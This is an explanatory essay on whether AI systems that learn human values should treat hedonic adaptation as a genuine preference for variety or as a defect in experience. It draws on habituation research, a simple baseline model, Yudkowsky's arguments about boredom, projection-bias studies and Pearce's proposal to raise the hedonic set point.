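# Hedonic Adaptation: Should AI Systems That Learn Human Values Treat It as a Preference or a Defect?

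## What hedonic adaptation is and why a value learner must classify it

Hedonic adaptation is the weakening of a good or bad feeling while its cause persists or recurs. A pay rise that thrilled someone in January may feel ordinary by June, and a prisoner who could hardly bear his cell in the first week may find it tolerable by the twentieth. Psychologists have tried to model the process since the 1940s, and economists have included it in theories of consumption. A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, reports or feedback and acts on the result. Such a system will often learn from people whose enjoyment of something is fading, so its designers have to decide how it should treat that change.

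A listener discovers an album she loves and plays it every day. She enjoys it a little less each time, and after three weeks she puts on something else. A value learner in her music service has her play history and perhaps some ratings. It could infer that she likes variety, in which case the service should bring her new music. It could infer that she has a lasting taste for this album but a fault in her capacity for enjoyment has spoiled it, in which case the service should look for a way to keep the old pleasure, perhaps with an unfamiliar live recording. Or it could infer that her loss of interest is temporary, in which case the service should hold the album back for a while and offer it again later. The same history supports all three interpretations, and each leads to different advice.

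### Related terms

Rankin and colleagues (2009), quoted in the review *Habituation to pain*, define habituation as a declining response to a repeated stimulus that is not due to tiredness of the senses or muscles. In *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) describe laboratory animals that will work to switch on a light, but whose effort drops markedly within a single session. Fullness cannot explain the drop because the animals do not consume the light. When the reward is food or water, researchers can test whether fullness explains the drop by introducing an unrelated new stimulus. If the animal then works harder again for the old reward, fullness alone did not cause the drop.

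Satiation is a temporary loss of appetite for something just consumed. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) gives the example of a rich dinner, which appeals less after a heavy lunch. By the next day the appetite is back. *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015) cites an experiment in which people ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks and did not tire of it. The chapter uses "satiation" more loosely, for any drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption. One study it describes fits the narrower definition poorly, because people who heard the chorus of their favourite song twenty times had recovered little of their liking for it three weeks later. Withholding the listener's album may therefore restore their enjoyment of it, but perhaps not soon.

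Tolerance is the need for a larger dose of a drug to get the same effect. The larger dose restores the effect, at least for a time, whereas a second dinner does nothing for someone who is already full. Tolerance depends on context as well as chemistry. *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) describes experiments in which Siegel and colleagues gave rats gradually increasing doses of heroin until they could survive amounts that would have killed them at the outset. The rats were protected only when injected at the usual time and place. In a new location, the same dose was often fatal.

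Hedonic adaptation is broader than any of these because it includes feelings about lasting circumstances. It can work through the senses, but also through attention, interests and interpretation. Someone who loses mobility, for example, may take up Scrabble in place of tennis. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish two forms of it using the case of a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. In both forms, the cell stops feeling terrible. If his neutral point has shifted, he begins to care a good deal about getting a nine-foot cell, but if he has become desensitised, the larger cell no longer attracts him. A learner that observed only his improved mood could not tell whether to offer him more space. Some feelings also grow stronger over time, an effect psychologists call sensitisation. A disliked roommate, for example, can become more irritating each week.

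The hedonic treadmill, a claim about whole lives, comes from Brickman and Campbell's *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society* (1971). In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) summarise it as the view that people react briefly to good and bad events, soon return to neutral, and keep pursuing happiness in the mistaken belief that the next goal or relationship will bring it. An employee is on the treadmill if the pleasure of her pay rise has worn off and she now pins her hopes on a promotion whose pleasure will wear off too. If she has grown used to the pay rise but gets lasting satisfaction from her marriage, she has adapted to one thing without being on the treadmill. Early support came from studies of lottery winners and accident victims, which later researchers read more cautiously.

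A set point is the level of happiness to which, in theory, a person returns after good or bad events. Two colleagues may get the same pay rise and a year later be as happy as they were before it, one cheerful and the other gloomy, because their set points differ. Brickman and Campbell assumed that everyone's set point was neutral. Diener and colleagues reject that because people reported more positive than negative emotion in about three quarters of the samples in one review. They add that set points can change. If someone's set point is stable, that describes her long-run average happiness and does not imply that her pleasure in a particular album must fade.

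### Opponent processes

Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, proposed a mechanism that would produce tolerance. An event that arouses feeling sets off an *a* process, which rises quickly and stops when the event stops. The *a* process triggers a *b* process of the opposite hedonic sign, which starts late, builds slowly and fades slowly. The person's feeling at any moment is *a* minus *b*. It peaks early, while *b* is close to zero, then falls to a steady level as *b* builds. When the event ends, *b* outlasts *a*, so for a while the person feels the opposite of what she felt before.

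This can also account for tolerance if we assume that use strengthens *b* and disuse weakens it, while *a* stays much the same. New opiate users get a rush, then a milder euphoria, then a fairly short spell of craving and withdrawal. After some weeks of repeated doses, the rush is gone, the drug only brings them to something like normal, and withdrawal is intense and long. They now need a larger dose for *a* to exceed the stronger *b*. Solomon (1980) later restated the theory in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, where he treated habituation and tolerance as one phenomenon and applied the theory to jogging and sauna bathing as well as drugs.

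The best measurements in the 1974 paper come from dogs that Church and colleagues had given ten-second electric shocks while recording their heart rates. The first shocks raised the rate steeply, in some dogs by 150 beats a minute, and when the shock stopped the rate often dipped 20 to 30 beats below normal for up to a minute. After several sessions the shock barely raised the rate, but the dip afterwards sometimes exceeded 50 beats and took two to five minutes to pass. The rebound had grown as the reaction weakened, which is what should happen if *b* had grown. Simple contrast would instead predict a smaller rebound.

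The theory explains tolerance better than addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, accept that many people take drugs to escape withdrawal, but point out that people also become addicted to drugs with weak withdrawal, such as cocaine, and relapse months after any withdrawal has passed. Siegel's rats are also hard for the theory to explain, because a *b* process that grew through use alone should have protected them in any room. Solomon and Corbit allowed that an animal might learn to produce *b* in response to cues, and the theory needs that addition to account for Siegel's result.

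### Liking and wanting

Robinson and Berridge's explanation of addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Ordinary speech doesn't separate the two, and neither did most neuroscientists in the 1980s, who thought the brain chemical dopamine was the source of pleasure. Berridge and colleagues tested this in rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or drank on their own, but they showed the normal signs of enjoyment when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without appearing to like it more.

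People can even want something without noticing that they do. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users chose between a button that delivered saline and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more.

The difference between wanting and liking affects what a value learner's data measure. A play count is evidence of wanting, while a rating given just after the music stops comes closer to measuring liking. The listener might keep playing the album for weeks after she stopped enjoying it much, or drop it while she would still have enjoyed it. Adaptation in the strict sense is a decline in liking, so a learner with data only on choices observes it indirectly.

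### A simple model

The arithmetic of fading is easy to set out. What follows is an illustration, a stripped-down version of a form that Frederick and Loewenstein say modellers have used widely. Let *c* be what a person gets in a given period and *h* her baseline, the level she has come to expect. Then

felt pleasure = *c* − *h*

new *h* = *h* + *a*(*c* − *h*)

where *a*, a fraction between 0 and 1, sets the speed of adaptation (it has nothing to do with Solomon and Corbit's *a* process). Suppose ordinary music is worth 4 to the listener and her baseline matches it. The album is worth 8, and *a* is 0.5. She plays the album for four periods, goes back to ordinary music for three, and then returns to the album.

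| Period | Music | *c* | *h* | Felt pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | album | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | album | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | album | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | album | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | ordinary | 4 | 7.75 | −3.75 |
| 6 | ordinary | 4 | 5.88 | −1.88 |
| 7 | ordinary | 4 | 4.94 | −0.94 |
| 8 | album | 8 | 4.47 | 3.53 |

Each period she listens to the album, her pleasure is multiplied by 1 − *a*, here a half. Ordinary music, which felt neutral before she found the album, now feels like a loss, and the pause restores most of her pleasure only after three poor periods. Frederick and Loewenstein give a similar example, in which someone receives 5 units of some good on both Tuesday and Friday. The 5 units feel like +2 on Tuesday but −1 on Friday, because a windfall of 12 on Wednesday has raised the baseline. A low rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the thing itself has got worse.

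The model is too simple. It implies that any constant good ends up neutral, which is plainly false of pizza and sex, the examples in Frederick and Loewenstein's chapter. They suggest adding a constant for the pleasantness that an average instance still has. The baseline also does not always follow recent experience. Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 seem, from their memoirs, to have felt poor for the rest of their lives, whereas a baseline that tracked recent years would have come down. People also differ. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat from those whose enjoyment declines steadily or drops early.

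Baucells and Sarin add a satiation level to the moving baseline. Satiation rises when someone consumes more than her baseline and decays over time. They expect it to matter most over short intervals and the moving baseline to matter most over long ones. A diner can tire of sushi by the end of an evening and also, over a few years, come to expect good sushi. A value learner that modeled only one of these quantities would have to attribute both changes to it.

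### What the learner has to decide

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which formally specifies how good each outcome is for the person or agent concerned, and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Value learning includes inverse reinforcement learning, but can also use ratings, answers to questions and corrections.

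To infer values from choices, a learner must assume a planner, which is the procedure, perfect or faulty, by which a person turns a reward function into choices. Suppose a diner orders fish nine nights out of ten. A learner that assumes she plans well will infer that she prefers fish. A learner that assumes she always orders the first dish on the menu, which is usually fish, will infer almost nothing about her tastes from the same orders.

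Suppose the music service's learner models the listener with a reward function that gives each record one fixed number and a planner that picks the best record, apart from occasional random slips. Under this model, she should play the album indefinitely with occasional days off, which makes it very hard to explain why she played it for three weeks and then stopped. If the designers keep these assumptions, the learner will probably give the album a middling value that reflects neither her early delight nor her later boredom. Leaving adaptation out of the model is therefore also a poor way of classifying it.

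The designers have to change something, and her choices alone may not show them what. The baseline model does not settle it either, because it describes what she feels, while a reward function is supposed to specify what is good for her. Someone could accept every number in the table and still ask whether the service should promote *c*, *c* − *h*, or some other function of both.

There are three main answers. On the preference view, adaptation is part of what she values, and it belongs in the reward function along with the variety it leads her to seek. On the defect view, she values the album as much as she ever did, and adaptation is a fault in how she experiences it. The learner should keep that fault out of the reward function and may try to correct it. On the changing-state view, adaptation is a condition like hunger or fatigue, neither a value nor a fault, and the learner should track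 it because what is best for her depends on it.

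## The case that adaptation is part of what people value

On the preference view, nothing went wrong when the listener put her album away. She had got what she could from it and wanted something else. She might add that she would not want to be someone who could play one record for the rest of her life and never enjoy it less.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gave this idea its best-known defence in a series of essays about what would make a very long future worth living. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he puts boredom beside sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would cost the future most of its value. Extended to value learners, the argument runs as follows:

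- Evolution gave people boredom because it made them explore, and exploring helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.
- People now want novelty for its own sake, whether or not exploring brings them anything else.
- The fading of pleasure in repeated things is part of that want.
- A value learner should therefore include the fading, or the variety it calls for, in the reward function.

Yudkowsky argues for the claims about evolution and novelty. The conclusion about value learners depends on a claim that is not part of his argument, which links novelty to fading pleasure.

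### A means that became an end

Yudkowsky compares boredom with sexual desire. Sexual desire led to reproduction, but people enjoy sex even when using birth control because they inherited the desire, not the reason it evolved. They also inherited a restlessness that led their ancestors to better food and safer places, and they still feel it when they have nothing to gain by moving on.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent could do without the human taste for novelty. He gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have to explore, since better methods yield more paperclips, but it could do so by setting aside some resources for research. Meanwhile it would use the best method it had found, without variation, and it would cut back the research as the returns diminished. Yudkowsky then imagines aliens who also lack the taste for novelty. Their entire civilisation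 might replay a single level of one video game, the most thrilling they had found, while unconscious machines searched for a better one. If people wanted novelty only as a means, they should find nothing missing from the aliens' lives, since the machines would do all the exploring the aliens needed. Yudkowsky expects that people will find a great deal missing.

A designer who accepts this cannot count on an AI to value boredom just because it is intelligent. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes a mind that has every human value except boredom and spends the rest of time replaying a single optimised experience. The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar point in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, where an AI whose goal is to make tiny titanium cubes never tires of them.

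One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* objected that boredom is useful to almost any agent. An efficient searcher with plenty left to explore avoids returning to the same spot, and the paperclip maker settles into a routine only because it has run out of things to find. The reader added that people mostly don't get bored of food or sex, so human boredom varies with the task, as one would expect if it partly served other goals.

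This objection does not refute Yudkowsky, because an agent can explore without minding when the exploring stops. But his evidence that people do mind is their reaction to the aliens, and that reaction is hard to interpret. Readers who imagine the aliens' life will tend to imagine being bored by it, whereas the aliens enjoy every game as much as the first. The reaction is also not universal. Another commenter saw no reason to refuse a future as "orgasmium", matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, once people had met their obligations to others.

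### Which repetitions should bore us

Yudkowsky does not want people to tire of everything. He exempts breathing and cell division because they leave almost no room for variation and everything else depends on them. He also exempts very general activities such as thinking, learning from evidence and caring about conscious beings. Someone who got sick of learning from evidence and decided to believe whatever he read on 4chan would not have escaped from a rut, because what people learn from evidence varies enormously even though the activity stays the same.

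Games, books, jobs and conversations fall between these extremes, and he thinks people should seek novelty in them. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever should bore them, even if the pixels change colour slightly each time. He counts an activity as novel if it still has something to teach the person doing it. Several readers preferred a simpler rule, that people do not tire of things that serve a further goal. For example, few players get bored with jumping in Mario, because jumping helps them advance.

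Yudkowsky says that this is how boredom ought to work. He suspects that actual human boredom responds to cruder features of an activity, such as how predictable it is and how much effort it seems to take. So the listener's pleasure in her album may fade after twenty plays even though a musician could point out much that she has missed. If she values novelty in Yudkowsky's sense, her falling enjoyment is only a rough guide to what she values, and a learner that copied the fall into her reward function would copy its inaccuracies too.

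### Sequences that improve

Experiments on planning offer a different kind of support. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between free dinners while ignoring their existing plans. Of these, 86 per cent preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of those who chose French, 80 per cent wanted the dinner in one month rather than two, which looks like ordinary impatience. But when they had to schedule both dinners, one for each month, 57 per cent put the Greek dinner first. The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Since most people eat at home on most nights anyway, this version did little more than remind the students that they were choosing a sequence. In two further studies in the paper, more than three quarters of participants favoured sequences that improved.

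People also like to spread good things out. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 visitors to a Chicago museum to plan five Saturday dinners. When the plan contained one French dinner and four at home, 88 per cent wanted the French dinner on the third Saturday rather than the first. When both options ended with a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, only 49 per cent did. A learner that gives each dinner a fixed value and adds up the values cannot reproduce this shift, because the lobster dinner adds the same amount to both plans.

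Loewenstein and Prelec's own formula can reproduce it:

value = Σ*u* + *β*Σ*d* + *σ*Σ|*d*|

Here *u* is the pleasure of each period. After each period, *d* is the pleasure that an even spread would have given the person by then, minus the pleasure she has actually had. It is positive when more than an even share still lies ahead. A positive *β* means she likes things to improve, and a negative *σ* means she likes an even spread. The table applies the formula to a three-weekend version of the choice, which Yale students answered in much the same way. Dinner at home is worth 0, French 1 and lobster 2. The values *β* = 0.2 and *σ* = −0.3 are only for illustration.

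| Plan | Σ*u* | Σ*d* | Σ\|*d*\| | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| home, French, home | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| French, home, lobster | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| home, French, lobster | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |

More people choose the later French dinner when there is no lobster dinner, but more choose the earlier one when the sequence ends with lobster. Designers can therefore write a reward function that takes order and spacing into account, so the preference view is at least workable.

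A preference for improvement does not show that people value adaptation. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that adaptation is one cause of this preference, together with loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains. The baseline model from the previous section shows how this could work. Suppose the listener starts with a baseline of 4, adapts at a rate of 0.5, and hears records worth 4, 6 and 8. In that order, her felt pleasure is 0, 2 and 3, a total of 5. In the reverse order, it is 4, 0 and −2, a total of 2. Someone who cared only about feeling good, and who knew that she would adapt, would choose the improving order. She would be planning around adaptation, which does not require valuing it.

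Loewenstein and Prelec also consider the possibility that people see a sequence as a series of steps up and down and dislike the steps down, without forecasting their feelings. The choices were hypothetical, so the experiments don't show how people behave when the dinners are real. Loewenstein and Prelec warn that someone who plans to save the best for last may give in to temptation on the way. The two later studies also included only gains.

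### Knowing when one has had enough

People can also use fading pleasure as a sign to stop. A fourth slice of pizza usually pleases less than the first, and a diner may be glad of that sign. Economists call the benefit of one more unit marginal utility, and they expect it to fall as a person consumes more.

In *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, Henry and colleagues (2025) propose using this decline to limit what AI systems do repeatedly. Hormesis is a pattern in which something is beneficial in low doses and harmful in high ones. Coffee may be an example. A review of 12 studies linked drinking up to 600 millilitres a day with a lower risk of depression, and drinking more with a higher risk.

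The proposal treats each repetition of an action as a dose that sets off Solomon and Corbit's two opposed processes, a pleasant *a* process and an unpleasant *b* process that lasts longer. When repetitions come close together, the *b* processes pile up. As the number of repetitions grows, total pleasure rises to a peak and later falls below zero. The best number of repetitions is at the peak, and the limit is where total pleasure falls to zero. An AI would keep a library of these curves, estimate the curve for a new action from similar ones, and ask a human when it found no match.

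Henry and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that makes paperclips for an office of ten people. The best number for a single batch is 5, and the limit is about 12. The best rate for a steady supply is roughly one an hour, and the limit is about one and a half. An AI that kept within these limits would not turn the planet into paperclips.

Henry and colleagues produced these numbers without measuring anyone's pleasure. They decided that the office needed five paperclips, then adjusted one parameter of the *b* process until the curve peaked at five. Their simulation shows that such a curve can express a limit that someone has already chosen. They acknowledge that using pleasure as a proxy for human values has ethical implications they have not settled, and the paperclip example suggests one difficulty. An office needs only a few paperclips because it has only so many papers to hold together,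 and it would need no more even if its staff enjoyed every paperclip as much as the first.

Fading is also a poor stop signal in some cases where people most need one. Someone who has developed tolerance to a drug tends to take more of it, so the growing *b* process that is a reason for the AI to stop in Henry and colleagues' model can be a reason for the drug user to continue.

When a signal such as boredom is useful, people may value what it protects rather than the signal itself. *against against boredom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple agent that tries to maximise the number of future situations it can reach. It feels pleasure when that number rises and pain when it falls. When the number stays level, the agent could in principle feel anything, but humans seem to feel bad, which drives them to look for a way out. The post concludes that removing boredom would be wrong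 because it "optimizes for our feelings and not our well being". This is a good reason to leave boredom alone while people depend on it, and adaptation plays a similar role in simulations of learning agents. But the agent in the post cares about its options, and boredom only helps it to keep them growing. A commenter asked whether boredom would still have a place if people understood their own minds well enough to find the best options without it. If adaptation is a preference, boredom should still have a place, but the post's model doesn't explain why.

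### People who like repetition

The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, suggested that it described Yudkowsky's own idea of boredom rather than the human one. Hanson wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. If they want a new car every year or a promotion every two years, he argued, they want the status and neither expect nor want to learn anything.

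Yudkowsky replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since these people don't eat the same food every day or see the same film each time they go to the cinema. Another commenter mentioned people who play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times and love it. Readers suggested that these players notice finer details each time, or that playing against friends provides the variety. One of them added that if "novelty" can include watching the same film over and over, people may need a different word.

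That remark exposes a weakness in the replies. If everything people happily repeat counts as having some hidden novelty, no behaviour could show that a person doesn't care for novelty. Conceding that people differ would be safer, and it fits the previous section's finding that some people's enjoyment stays flat. The preference view can allow for this, since a value learner could estimate how much variety each person wants and let the Mario Kart player keep playing the same game. Hanson's point about status is harder to reconcile with that view. A learner that saw a man replace his car every year would infer that he values new cars, when he might be content with the old one if his neighbours stopped replacing theirs.

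### Boredom and habituation

A more damaging objection concerns what exactly fades. Yudkowsky once worried that removing the hedonic treadmill would come close to tampering with boredom, and for that reason, among others, preferred to look first at changing people's surroundings. A reader replied that the two are not close at all. Boredom is reading the same book every day and getting tired of it. Habituation, as the reader used the word, is getting a new book every day and no longer being delighted to have one. (This is looser than the definition in the previous section, because what repeats is the arrival of something new.)

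Suppose the listener's service sends her an excellent new album every Monday. In March she can't wait for Mondays. By October she still likes the albums well enough, but their arrival no longer excites her. She gets as much novelty as she did in March, so a reward function that credited variety would score both months equally. If she values novelty, she has lost some of her enjoyment of something she values. Her taste for variety gives her no reason to welcome that loss, and may give her a reason to regret it.

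One possible reply is that good events may get part of their quality from comparison with less good ones, as Yudkowsky suggested, in which case a life where pleasures never fade might not be possible. Someone could accept this claim about how pleasure works and still wish it worked differently. Another possible reply is that habituation, like boredom, pushes people to improve their lives. The reader who drew the distinction agreed that this might be true, but doubted that habituation was the best way to do it, and added that it is plainly bad in some cases, such as getting used to something that ought to make one angry.

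The preference for improvement does not justify habituation either, because a life can keep getting better without the person first getting used to each stage of it. In the baseline model, if the speed of adaptation is zero, the listener's baseline stays at 4. Records worth 4, 6 and 8 then give her 0, 2 and 4 units of pleasure. Her pleasure still increases with each record, and the total is 6, compared with 5 when she adapts.

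### The hundredth film and the hundredth life

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a puzzle about boredom later in 2009. Most people would pay far less than a hundred times the price of one ticket to see the same film a hundred times, and far less than a hundred times as much to save a hundred strangers as to save one. Yet Yudkowsky treats the first response as a gift of evolution that people should protect, and the second, known as scope insensitivity, as an error that they should correct. The puzzle is why a fading response would be good evidence about values when it concerns films but not when it concerns lives.

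One answer is that the comparison is unfair, because the hundred viewings are of one film while the hundred strangers are different people. A closer match would be a hundred different films, and many people would happily pay for those over a few years. This removes only some of the puzzle, because feelings about strangers also don't grow in proportion to the number of strangers, even when every stranger is different.

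Another answer appeals to diminishing returns. Suppose the value of *n* viewings is the square root of *n*, so that a hundred viewings are worth only ten times as much as one, and the value of *n* living people follows the same rule. About eight billion people are already alive, and at that point the curve is almost straight over any short stretch, so saving a hundred people is worth almost exactly a hundred times as much as saving one. The same rule therefore produces both boredom with repeated viewings and proportional concern for lives. But this works only for someone who values the total number of people alive. If she values the number of people she has personally saved, she starts at zero, and her hundredth rescue adds as little as her hundredth viewing.

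Wei Dai's own discussion points to a better answer. People value watching a film for the good feelings it gives them, so they lose the reason to watch when those feelings go, and it would be absurd to watch it a hundred times as if it were still exciting. Many people say, however, that they value a stranger's life whatever they happen to feel about it. For them, a weak feeling about the hundredth life is a failure to register value that is still there. Wei Dai points out that not everyone says this, and anyone who argues for valuing lives in proportion to their number needs to check that the same argument doesn't also apply to film viewings.

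On this answer, whether a value learner should treat adaptation as a preference or a defect depends on the good. If the listener wants music for the pleasure of hearing it, the learner should lower the value it assigns to the album as her pleasure fades, at least for now. If she values her friends or her health apart from how they make her feel, the learner should not lower the value it assigns to them when she gets used to them. The learner probably cannot tell from play counts and ratings which kind of good is involved.

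People sometimes regret adapting. Wei Dai mentions a music lover who regrets that a favourite piece no longer moves him as it first did, and a wife who wishes she were still as deeply in love with her husband as before. They might well remove those boredoms if they could. Wei Dai bets that people who thought it through would reduce some of their boredoms and keep others. He also warns against doing this carelessly, because someone who removed the wrong boredom might spend the rest of their life on the one thing that no longer bored them.

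## The case that adaptation is a defect

A music lover may regret that a favourite piece no longer moves him, even though it is as good as it ever was, he can still explain what is good about it, and he has not found anything better. The preference view does not account for this regret. On the defect view, he is right to regret the change because he has lost pleasure without gaining anything.

The argument that adaptation is a defect starts from the claim that how a life feels matters to how well it goes for the person living it. Adaptation makes a life feel less good without making the things in it worse. People adapt because adapting helped their ancestors reproduce, but that is no reason to keep adapting now. So, other things equal, removing adaptation would benefit people.

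In the baseline model from the first section, the listener played her album in five of the eight periods and got only about 4.5 units of pleasure in total. If her baseline had stayed at 4, the album would have given her 4 units every time and ordinary music would have felt neutral, for a total of 20.

Removing adaptation would also make bad feelings last longer. Suppose her circumstances worsen and she gets 1 unit per period instead of 4. With adaptation she feels −3, then −1.5, then −0.75, but without it she feels −3 for as long as the bad circumstances last. A defender of the defect view therefore has to treat only some adaptation as a defect, and will probably want people to keep adapting to grief and hardship.

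### Hedonists and non-hedonists

Philosophical hedonists believe that a life goes well exactly to the extent that it feels good. They need very little of the argument to call adaptation a defect. If it reduces a person's pleasure overall, it makes that person's life worse, whatever its evolutionary origin. But they cannot say that the album is worth as much as before, because they think it is worth only the pleasure it gives, and it now gives less.

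Someone who thinks that pleasure is one good among several can also accept the argument. Unlike a hedonist, she can add that a marriage is worth as much in its twentieth year as in its first, and that a wife whose feelings have cooled is failing to register what she has. But she has more to check before she agrees that other things are equal. If the listener stopped adapting and never looked for new music again, a non-hedonist might count the music she never got to know as a loss, while a hedonist would count only any pleasure she lost.

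A third kind of philosopher thinks a life goes well when the person living it gets what they want. In her view, feeling good improves a person's life only if they want to feel good. Nearly everyone does, so she can usually accept the conclusion, but she would make an exception for someone who understood the offer and preferred to keep adapting.

### Mistakes about future feelings

People are often bad at predicting their own feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life in a year, with or without a new kidney. A year later, those who had received a kidney rated their quality of life lower than they had predicted, while those still without one rated it higher. Similarly, assistant professors expected their tenure decisions to affect them more than former assistant professors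 reported being affected by theirs.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, explain such results by a general bias. People usually know in which direction their tastes will change, but they underestimate how far. (Noise may be an exception, since people expect to get used to it and often find it more irritating as time goes on.) The simplest version of the idea is

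ũ(*c*, *s* | *s′*) = (1 − *α*)*u*(*c*, *s*) + *α* *u*(*c*, *s′*)

Here *u*(*c*, *s*) is the pleasure *c* will give the person in her future state *s*, and *u*(*c*, *s′*) is the pleasure it would give her in her present state *s′*. Her prediction, ũ, lies between the two. If *α* is 0, she predicts correctly, and if *α* is 1, she assumes her tastes will never change.

Read and van Leeuwen tested this with office workers, who chose a snack to be delivered a week later. Some were to receive it in the late afternoon, when they would be hungry, and others just after lunch. The researchers also varied whether the workers were hungry when they chose. The table gives the share who picked an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a Mars bar.

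| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose when full | 56% | 26% |

If we assume that people chose correctly when their present state matched their future one, we can estimate *α*. Hungry workers choosing for after lunch should have picked unhealthy snacks 26 per cent of the time, but did so 42 per cent. Solving 42 = (1 − *α*) × 26 + *α* × 78 gives an *α* of about 0.31. The same calculation for full workers choosing for a hungry afternoon gives about 0.42. These values are rough because the percentages measure how many people chose a snack, not how much they enjoyed it.

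With an *α* of 0.4 and a baseline of 4 before she buys the album, the listener expects it to give her 4, 2.8, 2.2 and 1.9 units over the first four periods, a total of 10.9. She actually gets 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, a total of 7.5. If she has to give up something worth 9 to get the album, she will buy it and be worse off.

Loewenstein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to spending over a lifetime. A person who foresaw her adaptation would start modestly and let her spending rise, so that she always had a little more than she was used to. A person with projection bias plans to spend too much too early. As she gets used to her new standard of living, she is likely to spend even more than she planned, and she may decide to work longer to pay for it. Loewenstein and colleagues are cautious about the prediction that she will work longer, partly because people seem to predict their retirement dates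 fairly well.

A learner that inferred values from purchases alone would copy these mistakes. If someone paid a high price for a car, it would infer that the car was worth that much to her.

It is less clear that these prediction mistakes make adaptation a defect. People mispredict hunger in the same way, and nobody concludes that hunger is a defect. Better forecasts would also solve the problem. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson brought healthy people's predictions about illness closer to patients' own ratings by getting them to think more carefully about adaptation. A shop assistant, human or AI, could similarly ask a customer how much she still enjoys her last car.

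Still, a mistaken purchase may show what the buyer hoped for. If she paid for the car because she expected to go on enjoying it, she wanted lasting enjoyment, and adaptation prevented her from having it. A better forecast would have saved her money but wouldn't have given her the lasting enjoyment she wanted.

### Deleting adaptation or raising the set point

The philosopher David Pearce makes the best-known case for changing how people feel by changing their biology in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), though he does not propose abolishing adaptation. He argues partly as a negative utilitarian, someone who prioritizes reducing suffering over increasing happiness.

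Pearce's *The Abolitionist Project* (HedWeb, 2007), adapted from his talks, begins with wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres through implanted electrodes. It is the nearest thing to pleasure without adaptation. According to Pearce, it produces no tolerance and is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes. He objects that people in uniform bliss would be insensitive to their surroundings and would, for example, have no wish to raise children. He does not rule it out for the distant future, when machines might take care of everything unpleasant, but thinks aiming for it now would be imprudent.

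Pearce prefers to raise the set point. A small minority of people, whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, are exceptionally happy nearly all the time without being manic. They have better and worse days, and they respond sensibly to events. Pearce would like future parents to choose genes that give their children this temperament, and eventually a much happier one. These people would still adapt, and something would still serve the function that discontent serves now, but even their worst moods would be pleasant. He argues that intelligent creatures need to notice differences, and that they can do so at any level of happiness.

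To model Pearce's proposal, we can add 10 to every figure in the baseline model's pleasure column. The album now gives the listener 14 units on first hearing and 10.5 by the fourth period. When she goes back to ordinary music, she feels 6.25 instead of −3.75. She still tires of the album just as fast and has the same reason to look for something new. Because every option has gained the same amount, her choices need not change. As Pearce points out, someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven can keep that preference while enjoying both far more.

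This avoids Yudkowsky's worry that removing the treadmill would come close to tampering with boredom. But it also gives up part of the defect view, because Pearce faults only the level around which people's feelings vary and leaves the fading alone. After the change, the music lover would be much happier, but his favourite piece would still move him less than when he first heard it.

Removing adaptation itself would be harder to specify, let alone do. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that social scientists have treated adaptation too much like the dulling of a sense. Judgement, background assumptions, coping strategies and the person's surroundings also contribute. A drug might conceivably keep a brain circuit responding as strongly to the hundredth playing of a song as to the first. But it is hard to see how it could stop someone from coming to regard a large house as normal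 without also interfering with her ability to learn what is normal.

### Genes and baseline mood

Pearce's proposal depends on the set point having a biological basis that people could alter. Most of the evidence comes from studies of twins. If identical twins are more alike in happiness than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. They use it to estimate heritability, the share of the differences in happiness within a given population that is due to genetic differences.

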